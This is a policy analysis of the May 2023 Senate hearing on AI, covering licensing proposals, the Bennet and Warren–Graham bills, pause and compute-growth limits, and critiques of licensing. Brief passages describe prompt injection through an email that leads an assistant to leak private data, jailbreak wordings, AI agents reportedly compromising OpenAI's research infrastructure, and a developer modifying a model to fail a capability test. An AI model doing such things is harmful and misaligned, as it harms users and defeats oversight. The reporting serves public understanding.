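Graham modelled his idea on nuclear power. He said nobody can just build a nuclear plant, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses plants and governs how companies build them. The comparison implies stricter control than the FDA model. A drug company may develop a drug and test it on animals before it needs the FDA's permission to test it on people, but a power company needs permission before construction. Applied to AI, Graham's analogy would require a licence before training, although he did not say this explicitly and mostly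 spoke of "tools".

Welch made the same comparison near the end of the hearing and added independent testing to it. Altman called the comparison "a great analogy". Welch had concluded that Congress could never keep up with technology by itself. He said Congress had created commissions before, when railroads were exploiting farmers and when Wall Street had no rules. Pillsbury, a law firm that summarised the hearing for its clients, listed Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency.

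Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years and had spent most of his career enforcing laws, was more cautious. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them". He said he could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, including at the FDA and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Marcus and Altman had just recommended as models. The shortage of experts had already come up when Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he proposed. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

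Hawley distrusted agencies for another reason. He thought the industries they were supposed to watch usually ended up controlling them, and had for a century. Marcus had warned Welch about the same danger, regulatory capture, in which rules do little except burden small companies so heavily that only the big ones can comply.

Hawley asked Altman, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He suggested that Congress could create a private right of action, which would let anyone harmed by generative AI sue in federal court, individually or in groups. His examples of harm were false medical and election information. Altman, puzzled, asked whether people could not already sue OpenAI. Hawley answered that no federal law guaranteed them the right to sue for this kind of harm. Altman then said that clearer laws would definitely be good.

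Marcus replied that the plan would make many lawyers rich and would be too slow, since a lawsuit can last a decade or more. At that rate, a case about GPT-4 might end in 2033, long after other models had replaced it. Hawley asked whether he thought the courts were slower than Congress, and Marcus said he did in some ways. Hawley's better point was that companies respond to the threat of a lawsuit well before any verdict. He asked how IBM would like to face a claim for $100 billion.

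Marcus did not want to rule lawsuits out, but he thought the threat of them would leave gaps. Someone might use AI to produce billions of pieces of misinformation, and courts had no settled way of dealing with harm on that scale. Perhaps no single reader would have lost enough to sue, even if the effect on an election was large. It was also unclear whether AI companies were covered by Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from most claims over what their users post. Hawley said Congress could easily declare that they were not, and Marcus called this an important start.

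A right to sue would not have required developers to delay a release, though it might have led a cautious company to test for longer. The length of that delay would have depended on what the company's lawyers feared. An agency can act before anyone is hurt, which a court usually cannot do. Blumenthal saw no need to choose between an agency and lawsuits, and suggested that the duty of care Montgomery supported would fit well with a right to sue. The framework he and Hawley published in September included both a licensing body and legal liability.

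### The Digital Platform Commission Act

Two days after the hearing, Senator Michael Bennet reintroduced a 2022 bill to create a new agency, with Welch as co-sponsor. Axios reported in *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023) that the idea had gained momentum from the hearing and that the new version dealt more explicitly with AI. But the sponsors had started with social media, and the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* is mainly about online platforms.

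The bill would create a commission of five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, to regulate digital platforms. It would not require licences, so a company could launch a platform or an AI model without asking the commission. The word "licensee" occurs once, in a clause on reports of investigations, and is apparently left over from older communications law.

The changes for AI are mostly in the definitions. According to Akin Gump's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023), a law firm's summary, the new version clarifies that an "algorithmic process" includes one that generates content or makes decisions. The bill also treats a service's own AI-generated content as something a platform can offer to users. This seems intended to cover chatbots, but the drafting leaves some doubt. The bill defines a digital platform as a service that facilitates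 interactions "between users" and between users and sellers or the service itself. If a service has to do both, a chatbot that each person uses alone would not qualify. But the bill also exempts businesses that sell only a little online, and that exemption would be largely unnecessary unless the second kind of interaction were enough on its own.

The same problem affects its strongest rules, which are for "systemically important" platforms. To qualify, a platform must have significant engagement among its users, such as shared posts or groups, and a large national impact. Facebook clearly fits, but ChatGPT in 2023 probably did not, since Altman had described it to Senator Amy Klobuchar as a "single-player experience". The commission could still make more general rules for any digital platform, but the bill would not have covered a model in training, because such a model offers no service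 to anyone.

Within 180 days of the Senate confirming three commissioners, the commission would have to decide whether to require audits and public risk assessments for systemically important platforms. Akin Gump describes these as requirements, but the commission could decide against them. A separate 18-member council would draft codes of conduct, with six seats for the platforms, six for public-interest groups and academics, and six for technical experts. The council would take between 180 and 360 days over each draft, and the public would then have at least 45 days to comment, so even the fastest code would take more than seven months. The commission could also make rules without the council.

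In other respects, the bill addressed concerns raised at the hearing. It combined Welch's agency with Hawley's private right of action, so anyone who claimed that a platform had harmed them could complain to the commission or sue in federal court. Fines for knowing violations could reach 15 per cent of a platform's annual worldwide revenue. The bill authorised $100 million for the first year, rising to $500 million a year from 2027, and directed the commission to favour staff with backgrounds in fields such as computer science. Blumenthal might still have worried about funding, because the first year's budget was only $30 million more than Heim and Koessler's estimate of the compute cost of a single run of 10^26 operations.

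### The Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act

Graham's bill did include a licence. He announced it on 27 July 2023 with Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had not taken part in the hearing. A new commission would enforce the law alongside the FTC and the Justice Department, according to *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2023). Tech Policy Press' *Senators propose a licensing agency for AI and other digital things* describes the plan for an Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms as the main novelty in a 158-page bill that otherwise resembled earlier proposals.

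The bill would license companies rather than AI models. A summary from Senator Lindsey Graham's office gives Facebook, Google and Amazon as examples of the dominant platforms it was aimed at, and says such platforms could lose their licence to operate if they repeatedly broke the law. The Hill reported that this meant laws against anticompetitive conduct and harm to consumers. Graham had told Altman in May that nobody should build a powerful AI tool without a licence. But his bill based the requirement on the size of a company's platforms, regardless of what its AI models could do, so a startup without a dominant platform could train the most capable model in the world without a licence.

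A dominant company that also trained AI would have had a strong reason to obey the commission, since losing its licence would threaten its whole business. But revoking the licence would punish past misconduct on matters such as competition and privacy, without requiring the company to prove that its next model was safe or to wait before training it.

Under the bill, the commission could have demanded documents and testimony from platform operators and their employees. Anyone who wilfully refused would have faced a fine of up to $100,000 and a year in prison. Other provisions were meant to protect the commission from capture. Commissioners could not hold shares in any platform operator, no more than three of the five could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance.

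Neither bill became law. The Senate sent Bennet's bill to its Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it, and the Warren–Graham bill to its Judiciary Committee, whose members had questioned Altman in May. LegiScan's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) and *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) show no further action on either bill. Both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

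## What the hearing said about slowing AI down

For most of the hearing, the senators and witnesses talked about who should check AI models and when. They discussed whether to slow AI down only near the end, after Hawley listed the harms he feared, from lost jobs to corrupted elections. He said about 1,000 technology leaders, "everybody from Andrew Yang to Elon Musk", had recently called for a six-month moratorium on any further AI development, and asked whether they were right.

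Marcus had signed that letter and thought Hawley had described it wrongly. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he said that about 27,000 people had signed, and that they wanted to halt only systems like GPT-5, the expected successor to GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the letter, gives a similar account in *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit*, which describes a pause of at least six months on the largest and riskiest experiments. When Hawley kept asking whether Marcus himself endorsed the moratorium, Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He was not sure that work on GPT-5 had to stop, but he wanted a moratorium on deployment until developers had good safety cases.

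Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. But he thought "the frame of the letter is wrong", and he preferred safety standards to "a calendar-clock pause". He expected that developers would sometimes find something they did not understand and need to pause, but he had not seen that yet. Hawley took this to mean that Altman was comfortable with all the risks of existing AI. Altman explained that he was talking about training. He said nothing had made OpenAI worry that it would create something dangerous while training its next model, though he added that this might happen.

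If OpenAI kept to that schedule, a six-month pause starting on the day of the hearing would not have delayed GPT-5. A fixed-length pause affects only developers that would otherwise have started a large training run during it, and OpenAI, the best-known developer, was between runs.

Montgomery wanted to "use the time to prioritize ethics" instead of pausing development. Hawley asked whether a pause would help with that. She said she was not sure how practical a pause was. Hawley used her remark to move on to his idea of letting people sue, and did not say whether he supported a pause.

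Blumenthal and Cory Booker then rejected a six-month halt to training, and nobody in the discussion defended it. Blumenthal said "the world won't wait" and that he would be very worried about "a flat stop sign", though he supported safeguards. Booker said nobody was going to pause, because no enforcement body could make them. Marcus, the witness who had signed the letter, agreed that a pause was unrealistic and said he had signed to draw attention to the problems.

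### Marcus's limit on the size of a release

Marcus instead proposed limiting how many people could use a product that outsiders had not reviewed. He told Blumenthal that a developer could release a system to a million or ten million people, but not to 100 million or a billion. People might then discover any risks while there was still time to "close the barn doors".

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million. If a million people use it, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one case. With ten million users, a case is almost certain and the expected number is ten, while a developer that went straight to 100 million users would expect about 100. Releasing to ten million people first would therefore reveal the problem with a tenth as many people harmed, as long as somebody recognised the cases and reported them. That is presumably one reason Marcus also wanted an agency to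 monitor products after release.

This reasoning doesn't work for every harm. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, one user would be enough, and that person might be among the first ten million. Some harms, such as a small shift in an electorate's opinions, may not be visible until the audience is very large.

OpenAI already did something similar. In his written testimony, Altman described releasing models "to gradually larger groups of people" while the company kept improving its safeguards. He told Chris Coons that it would not go well if a company built a very powerful system in secret and then released it to the whole world at once. Altman and Marcus both wanted models released in stages, but Marcus's plan would have required an outside review before the largest release, whereas OpenAI decided for itself.

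Marcus did not intend his limit to slow research, which he said the country needed "to keep pace with our foreign rivals". But a company limited to ten million users would lose income and might have less to spend on its next model.

### Would rivals keep going?

Blumenthal's argument rests on the premises that foreign developers would continue while American ones paused, and that falling behind them would be worse than the dangers a pause might avert. Altman had raised a similar concern with Peter Welch, warning that one risk of a new agency was that it could slow American industry so much that China or another country made faster progress.

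The first premise is plausible if the United States pauses alone, but the second depends on the size of the American lead, which nobody at the hearing estimated. A six-month pause would shorten that lead by at most six months, so if the United States were a year ahead, it would still be ahead afterwards.

Other countries might also agree to slow down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on an essay that recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with companies in several countries developing AI slowly instead of racing in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said that companies should be open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so outside groups could check on them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes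 a stricter agreement that would halt dangerous advances in capability but let people keep using current, safe AI. These proposals describe terms that rivals could accept, but they are not evidence that China would, so Blumenthal's worry stands until someone negotiates an agreement and finds a way to verify it.

His argument also counts against a growth limit, and more heavily if the United States adopts one alone. Suppose American and foreign developers start with equal training compute and both quadruple it each year. If the Americans stop growing for six months and then resume at the old rate, the foreign developers will have twice as much compute, and the ratio will stay there. If a law instead limits the Americans to doubling their compute each year, the foreign developers will have twice as much after one year, four times as much after two and eight times as much after three. A country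 could keep such a limit for long only if it started far ahead or could raise the limit as rivals caught up.

This objection would not apply to a growth limit or a pause that every country accepted. Governments might accept a shared growth limit more readily than a pause, since their companies could keep improving their models.

### Who could enforce it?

Booker argued that a pause needs a body that can force developers to stop, and that no such body existed. He was right about the situation in May 2023. Two weeks after the hearing, the Future of Life Institute, which had published the open letter calling for a pause, wrote in *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) that it saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

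But no body existed to license AI models either, and the senators had spent much of the morning discussing how to create one. If Congress gave it the power, an agency that can refuse one developer permission to train a model could refuse every developer for six months. Booker's objection therefore applies to a voluntary pause, or one that must start within weeks, but not to a pause that Congress writes into law and funds an agency to enforce.

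Altman had given reasons to think enforcement was possible, although he was talking about international standards. He told Dick Durbin that few chips were competitive for training the largest models, and that the United States had power over the companies involved. He also told Booker that relatively few companies would be able to build the most advanced models, which had the benefit of leaving fewer to watch closely.

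Keep the Future Human, a later proposal, would use this American influence. In one of its examples, the executive branch asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 operations. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. This would enforce an absolute ceiling, but a pause could use the same kind of order.

A limit on compute growth would be harder to enforce than a pause. To enforce a pause, an inspector has to find out whether anyone is doing a forbidden training run. To enforce a growth limit, the inspector also has to know how much compute the developer used the year before, and both sides have to count it the same way. The counting rules can become detailed. Under those in Keep the Future Human, if a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output, the compute used for both counts towards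 the small model's total, but compute used for trial models that people judge unsuccessful and discard does not. Inspections would also have to continue for as long as the limit lasted.

Booker had said earlier that there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Marcus answered that there were "more genies yet to come", such as machines that could really improve themselves, which he thought might take two years or 20. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had a model that could work as an automated research intern, carrying out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. As Booker said, the models that existed in 2023 could not be un-invented, but governments could still have slowed the development of later ones.

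### What happens after six months?

Altman objected that a six-month pause would leave open what to do when it ended, asking, "Do we pause for another six?" A pause makes AI safer only if something useful happens during it, and setting an end date does not ensure that.

This is a good argument against a pause with no plan attached, but it is less fair to the letter, whose signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, an auditing and certification system, and liability for harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking In The Pause* (2023) followed on 12 April and recommended, among other policies, regulating organisations' access to computing power. So a plan for the six months existed before Altman asked his question. Congress probably would not have carried it out in time, since neither of the agency bills described earlier had become law by January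 2025.

Altman's alternative, requiring models to meet safety standards before training, has a similar gap. If the standards aren't finished when a developer is ready to start, the developer must either go ahead without them or wait, which would be a pause with no end date. Altman's answer to Hawley suggests that he would have gone ahead, because he saw no reason not to train another model. He wanted training to continue by default until someone found a reason to stop, but the letter's signatories wanted the largest projects to stop while people worked on making them safe.

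*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a more specific version of the pause Altman thought might one day be necessary. If tests found sufficiently dangerous capabilities, all the leading developers would pause certain research and development. Altman did not say whether one company's discovery of such capabilities should make the others pause. Without an agreement to pause together, the company that makes the discovery has to choose between continuing and letting its competitors overtake it.

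OpenAI did pause some training for two weeks in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the company acted on 20 July, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The pause followed a specific discovery, as Altman had predicted. But The Next Web also found that the company's compute "moved rather than stopped", so the pause probably delayed OpenAI's progress by less than two weeks.

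Altman's question about what comes after a pause is a weaker objection to a growth limit, which does not need an end date. A growth limit can also prevent a sudden jump when work resumes. A commenter on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a ban on large training runs leads to rapid catch-up growth once it ends, and that this period seems the most dangerous. For example, a developer that doubles its training compute every six months and skips one run because of a pause may make its next run four times as large as its last. Under a limit that let compute double each year, each six-monthly run could be only about 1.4 times as large as the one before.

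The problem returns if a government lifts the growth limit. If the law let training runs double in size each year for three years when they could have quadrupled each year, developers might have enough chips for a run eight times larger than the law had allowed. A government could avoid a sudden jump by raising the limit gradually.

### The Future of Life Institute's memorandum

Blumenthal entered a 15 May 2023 memorandum from the Future of Life Institute into the hearing record. The record's online text lists the memorandum but omits its contents, so it does not show whether the institute asked the subcommittee for limits on compute.

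Two weeks after the hearing, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023) called for audits of a developer's safety and security measures before it began a large training run. It also recommended licensing rules that would require developers to prove their most powerful systems were suitable for deployment. In a later summary, the institute added a duty to register large accumulations of computing resources. The audits could have delayed a training run, but none of these measures would have capped how much larger each run could be than the last.

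### What OpenAI wrote about growth

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had raised both independent review before developers train future systems and a limit on compute growth. At the hearing, Altman supported checks before training but did not mention the limit, and Hawley asked him only about a pause. Six days later, *Governance of superintelligence* described two ways for leading developers to coordinate. They could agree to a yearly limit on capability growth, or major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would become part of. Limiting capability instead of compute would have made the limit harder to apply, for the same reasons that a capability threshold is harder to apply. The second post also argued that stopping superintelligence altogether would require "something like a global surveillance regime". OpenAI could consistently oppose a halt and still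 consider slower growth, but the senators heard only about its opposition to a halt.

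## The dispute over whether licensing would work

Altman gave the senators only an outline of a licensing regime. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper published in July, made a much fuller case for one.

Eight of the paper's 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI company or its research lab: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere For AI. A ninth had worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. Most of the others came from universities and think tanks. Being listed did not commit authors or their employers to every claim. The paper compares AI to four licensed industries, including air travel and banking, and Altman had made the same four comparisons in written answers the month before. The paper is therefore better read as a fuller statement of a view OpenAI shared than as independent support for that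 view.

### Three problems

Anderljung and colleagues were concerned with models that could severely threaten public safety, for example by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. They argued that regulating particular uses of AI, as Montgomery had proposed, would miss some of these dangers.

One reason is that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add compute, but particular skills can improve abruptly. Researchers had seen this with arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, although they disagreed about how real the jumps were. A model can also gain abilities after release, when users train it on specialised data, connect it to tools such as a search engine, or tell it to reason step by step. A test before release can therefore miss abilities the model will have a year later.

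Developers also struggle to stop a released model from causing harm, which Anderljung and colleagues call the deployment safety problem. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the training. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send out the user's private data. Many harmful requests also look harmless, since an advertiser and a propagandist both ask for persuasive text.

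The remaining problem is proliferation. Training a leading model in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, but running a finished one was far cheaper. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model that February, and within a week people had posted it on public websites. Rivals can also rebuild a model without stealing it. Outside researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind seems to have needed only seven months to develop a language model that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3.

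These problems are the argument for requiring permission in advance, because a regulator can impose a fine only after the harm is done and cannot recall a model once copies have spread.

### From voluntary standards to licences

Anderljung and colleagues first proposed that governments help experts agree on safety standards and use reports, audits and whistleblower protection to find out what developers were doing. They then described three increasingly strict ways to get developers to follow the standards: voluntary certification, a regulator that can fine offenders, and a licence.

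A licence to deploy would work much like drug approval, with the developer showing that a model met the standards before releasing it widely. This might not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use unreleased models themselves. A company might never release a model and instead sell the inventions it produces with it. A licence to develop could require a company to protect its models from theft, keep a register of incidents and assess the risks before each training run. Governments already control some research in this way. American developers of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to test them, and people who work with certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

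The assessed risk would determine how a developer could release a model. A model with no severe risks would face no extra restrictions. If the assessment's results were uncertain, the developer would monitor the model for perhaps 12 months. If some uses were dangerous, the developer might have to check its customers' identities and restrict further training. If the developer could not reliably control severe risks, it would have to hold back the model and should consider deleting it.

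They also had reservations. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI, where other regulation looked inadequate, and that it could overburden developers of 2023's models. Rules written too early might be hard to change. A licence could concentrate power in the companies that held one, and a government could abuse its power to refuse one. Developers might move abroad, though a rule covering every model offered to people in a country would remove much of the incentive to leave.

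"Frontier AI Regulation" also reported disagreement over which models to cover. Its main definition depended on dangerous capabilities, which someone would first have to assess. Some of its authors preferred to cover any model that went beyond existing capabilities, for instance by using more training compute than any model already deployed. They gave 10^26 operations as an example threshold and suggested that a formula could lower it as algorithms improved. The group as a whole was not fully satisfied with any definition it considered.

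### A limit on the size of each step

One standard they suggested for the future, which is close to a growth limit, is that developers avoid "large jumps" in capability between models. A regulator could define a large jump as more than a certain multiple of the compute used for the largest model "known to be safe", adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

They did not specify the multiple. Suppose it were 4, and it took a year to establish that each new model was safe. If better methods made compute three times as effective during that year, the next model could use only a third more operations than the last.

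But the standard limits the size of each step, not the number of steps in a year. If developers could establish safety in three months, they could take four steps a year, and a multiple of 4 per step would allow capability, measured this way, to grow 256-fold. Capability actually grows about 15-fold a year, if compute grows 5-fold and better methods add a factor of 3. At that pace, a multiple of 4 would slow the leading developers only if establishing safety took more than about six months.

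### Would a licence protect the leading companies?

The advocacy group Americans for Prosperity called licensing "Sam Altman's regulatory moat" in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, published the week of the hearing. It argued that compliance costs would hinder competition and help China catch up.

Marcus had warned about regulatory capture at the hearing, and Hawley preferred lawsuits partly because he had a similar distrust of agencies. Altman had partly answered this concern before Marcus raised it by telling Welch that the pressure should fall on the companies in the lead. His proposed exemption for less capable models would have served that aim, but a startup that wanted to overtake OpenAI would eventually have needed approval from an agency that OpenAI had dealt with for years.

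Experience in other industries partly supports the critics. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) cites a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion, though that figure includes research and so greatly overstates the cost of approval. Another study it cites found that new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established manufacturers. The evidence on occupational licensing is mixed. A 2015 White House report found that it reduces employment in the licensed jobs, but other studies found that service improved when licensing was extended to unregulated parts of health care.

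Anderljung and colleagues expected a compute threshold to limit the problem, since a company that can afford a very large training run can usually afford to comply. If a review cost $5 million, it would add only 7 per cent to the estimated $70 million compute cost of a run of 10^26 operations. They also suggested subsidies for smaller developers and powers to stop licensed companies from abusing their dominance.

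The AI industry would be somewhat concentrated even without licensing, because few companies can afford the largest training runs. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Marcus feared "a kind of technocracy combined with oligarchy", in which a few companies influence what people believe.

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing would make the AI market more concentrated, and that concentration is itself a safety risk. If thousands of apps depend on one model, a security flaw in it can expose them all. If many employers use the same model to screen applications, they may all reject the same person.

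Congress has not created a licensing regime, so nobody can measure its effect on competition in AI. But the exemption Altman proposed for smaller firms would have shrunk if Congress had fixed the threshold at 10^26. On the estimate given earlier, about 30 models will have passed that threshold by the start of 2027, though probably from well under 30 developers, because a leading company usually trains several models. Epoch AI sees two options for regulators, one of which is to raise the threshold over time. That would restore the exemption for smaller firms, but it would also exempt models that had needed a licence a year or two before.

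### Could a government enforce it?

Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that malicious developers can ignore a licensing law. A government could require data centres to report customers who use a lot of compute, but any given level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of mid-2023, took 60 days to train on 384 chips, which they estimated cost under $1 million. A government would need "increasingly draconian surveillance measures" and unprecedented cooperation from other countries to keep control as costs fell.

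This objection is weaker against a licence for only the largest models. In 60 days, Falcon's chips could have performed at most about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of 10^26. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy 20,000 such chips for half a year, which would be much harder to hide. And although each level of capability gets cheaper to reach, the largest runs keep growing, so few developers can afford them.

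Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that a licence above a compute threshold might be more feasible, but thought it would gain "a few years of time" at most. The fall in cost calculated earlier, from $70 million to about $1.4 million in three and a half years, supports their view.

The main disagreement is over how useful those years would be. Anderljung and colleagues wanted society to prepare other defences that would remain useful after capable models had spread, such as having companies that make synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. They also accepted that if millions of people could afford to build such models, governments should put more effort into regulating how the models are used and protecting against misuse. So a licence may be useful for a few years if governments use the time to prepare, but it can't permanently stop a particular capability from spreading.

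The enforcement objection also weakens the charge of protectionism, because a licence that nobody could enforce would not keep out OpenAI's competitors. Both objections can be true only if startups obey the law while criminals and foreign developers ignore it.

Guha and colleagues expected law-abiding companies to look for ways around the rules too. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell below the limit. An AI developer could similarly keep a training run just under a compute threshold, or modify a model so that it failed a capability test. The regulator would have to decide whether this defeated the rule's purpose or served it, since a company that stays under a threshold may be avoiding the risk.

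Public test scores could expose some unlicensed models. Epoch AI looks for large models whose developers have not disclosed their compute by searching leaderboards for scores that match those of models known to have used more than 10^25 operations. A regulator could do the same, but it would not find a model that its developer kept private. A high score can also come from better methods rather than more compute.

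### Open models and the letters to the subcommittee

Open models create another gap, because someone could download a model trained with less compute than the threshold and train it further until the total exceeded it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal requirements for releasing open models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. They generally supported open models, but thought developers should perhaps withhold the most dangerous ones until they knew how to release them safely.

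Stability AI, which had helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion, defended open models in a letter to Blumenthal and Hawley three days before the hearing (Stability AI, 2023). The company argued that outsiders can check an open model for flaws, that small firms can build on it, and that a bank could adapt it without giving confidential data to another company.

Stability AI warned that "overbroad rules could eliminate the open innovation" that these benefits depend on. It wanted oversight to be based on a model's risks, which depend on more than its size. For example, an application that can make payments or publish online may be riskier than one that runs in isolation. The company did not oppose all regulation, and suggested measures for those who provide compute, develop models and build applications. Its argument supports a narrow licence over a broad one, but leaves open what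 to do about a dangerous model that anyone can download.

The hearing record also lists a letter from Chamber of Progress (2023), a technology industry group. The group asked for a national privacy law and rules against biased AI, such as tools that had led judges to grant bail less often to Black defendants. The letter does not mention licensing. Chamber of Progress' *Senate hearing with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman focuses on generative chatbots*, a statement issued after the hearing, noted that some lawmakers wanted AI tools licensed and complained that they had less vision for AI's benefits than for its risks. The record's online text omits the contents of both letters, but copies are available elsewhere online.

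### Would the regulator know what to test?

Guha and colleagues thought licensing would require tests that did not yet exist. Researchers had no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk. A crash test works because regulators know how people use cars and how cars commonly crash, but a general-purpose AI model has no single use for a test to imitate.

Developers also change their models frequently after release, so lawmakers would have to decide when an update needs a new licence. The FDA has begun to let makers of AI medical devices describe certain future updates in their first application, so that one approval covers them. Updates are easier to describe in advance for a device with a single purpose than for a chatbot.

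Even a regulator with good tests might not enforce its rules. Guha and colleagues cite a study of a sample of clinical trials in which almost 55 per cent had broken federal reporting rules. The law allowed fines of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided imposing them.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell examined whether the drug approval system that Marcus admired could work for advanced AI. They thought a simple copy would fit badly, partly because the product is hard to define and nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms. A regime designed for AI might avoid some of these problems.

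Anderljung and colleagues also wanted better tests and more expert staff before governments imposed strict rules. There has been progress since, including AISI's tests and the assessment that helped persuade OpenAI to slow its work on Astra. But a law would still need a pass mark that a court could apply.

Guha and colleagues also doubted whether licensing AI models would prevent the harm people feared most. They showed that Wikipedia gave much the same pointers on causing a pandemic as chatbots had in a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and suggested that controlling laboratories and materials might work better. AISI later found that barriers to risky laboratory work were eroding, which makes the comparison with Wikipedia less reassuring for newer models, but controls on materials would be useful in either case.

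Guha and colleagues worried that a regulator would have too many models to review, since Hugging Face alone hosted more than 120,000. A high compute threshold would exclude nearly all of them. The FDA approved 221 AI medical devices in 2023, several times the total number of models Epoch AI expects to have passed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. Even at a threshold of 10^25, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts only 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028. That number looks manageable, although each review would be much harder than checking a device that does one job. The number would rise if the regulator lowered the threshold to keep up with more efficient training.

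If licensing reviews took as long as the FDA's drug reviews, an AI model could be well out of date by the time it was approved. The FDA took a median of 2.8 years to review new drugs between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, though researchers found that the agency may have saved time by relying on less evidence. If the largest AI training runs grow fivefold each year, they grow almost fourfold in 10.1 months and about 90-fold in 2.8 years. Guha and colleagues warned that overly onerous licensing requirements could become a partial ban. How much the wait slowed research, and not only sales, would again depend on whether the review had to finish before the next training run.

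Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief based on the same research, favoured independent audits under government oversight and a system for reporting harmful incidents, both of which need fewer new staff. It also warned that a single AI regulator could duplicate or conflict with the work of existing agencies. Reports and audits would help officials learn which tests matter, but would not by themselves give anyone the power to stop a dangerous release.

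Other critics thought Altman's licence covered too little. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argued that licensing alone was not enough, especially if it applied only to the most capable models. Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a joint statement with the youth organisation Encode Justice, supported a tiered licence to address both existing harms and future dangers. Such a licence would address Brookings' complaint but give the regulator many more systems to examine.

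### Would the courts allow it?

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines how developers might challenge a licensing law. The First Amendment may partly protect a model's algorithms or outputs, but not enough to rule out regulation. Developers could also argue that the licensing agency had exceeded its authority or failed to follow required procedures, so Congress would need to define the agency's powers carefully.

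The Constitution also requires fair procedures, known as procedural due process, before the government takes away certain legal interests. The law would therefore have to define clearly when a developer acquires such an interest in its model. This could matter most when an agency revokes a licence, because the developer has already paid for the model and may have customers who depend on it. When an agency refuses permission to train, the company has not yet built the model.

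## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley spent the summer of 2023 turning the May testimony into a plan for legislation. Hawley began alone, announcing five principles for an AI law on 7 June. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023) lists a right to sue, protection of personal data, age limits, a block on AI technology going to or coming from China, and a licensing system. The licensing requirement had no capability threshold and would have applied to anyone working on generative AI models, from the maker of a small image generator to OpenAI.

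By late July the two senators had also introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, because witnesses had told them that the legal shield for online platforms should not protect AI companies. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by seven companies. Blumenthal praised the commitments, but said at his next hearing, four days later, that they were "unspecific and unenforceable".

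### What the July witnesses wanted

The three witnesses on 25 July were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on the methods behind modern AI. Russell had studied for a decade how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

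According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Amodei wanted new models to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before their developers could release them to the public. Outside testers and the government's national security experts would run some of the tests. He was "very agnostic" about whether a new agency or an existing one should be in charge. He did not ask for a licence by name, but the requirement would work much like one for a company that wants to sell a model. It would not have stopped anyone from training a model or using it internally.

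Amodei's main concern was biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months studying the danger with biosecurity experts and found that AI tools could already fill in some of the hard steps in making such weapons, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that the tools would fill in all of those steps within two or three years, and wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026. He also warned that without better ways to measure danger, any regulator's approval would be "a rubber stamp".

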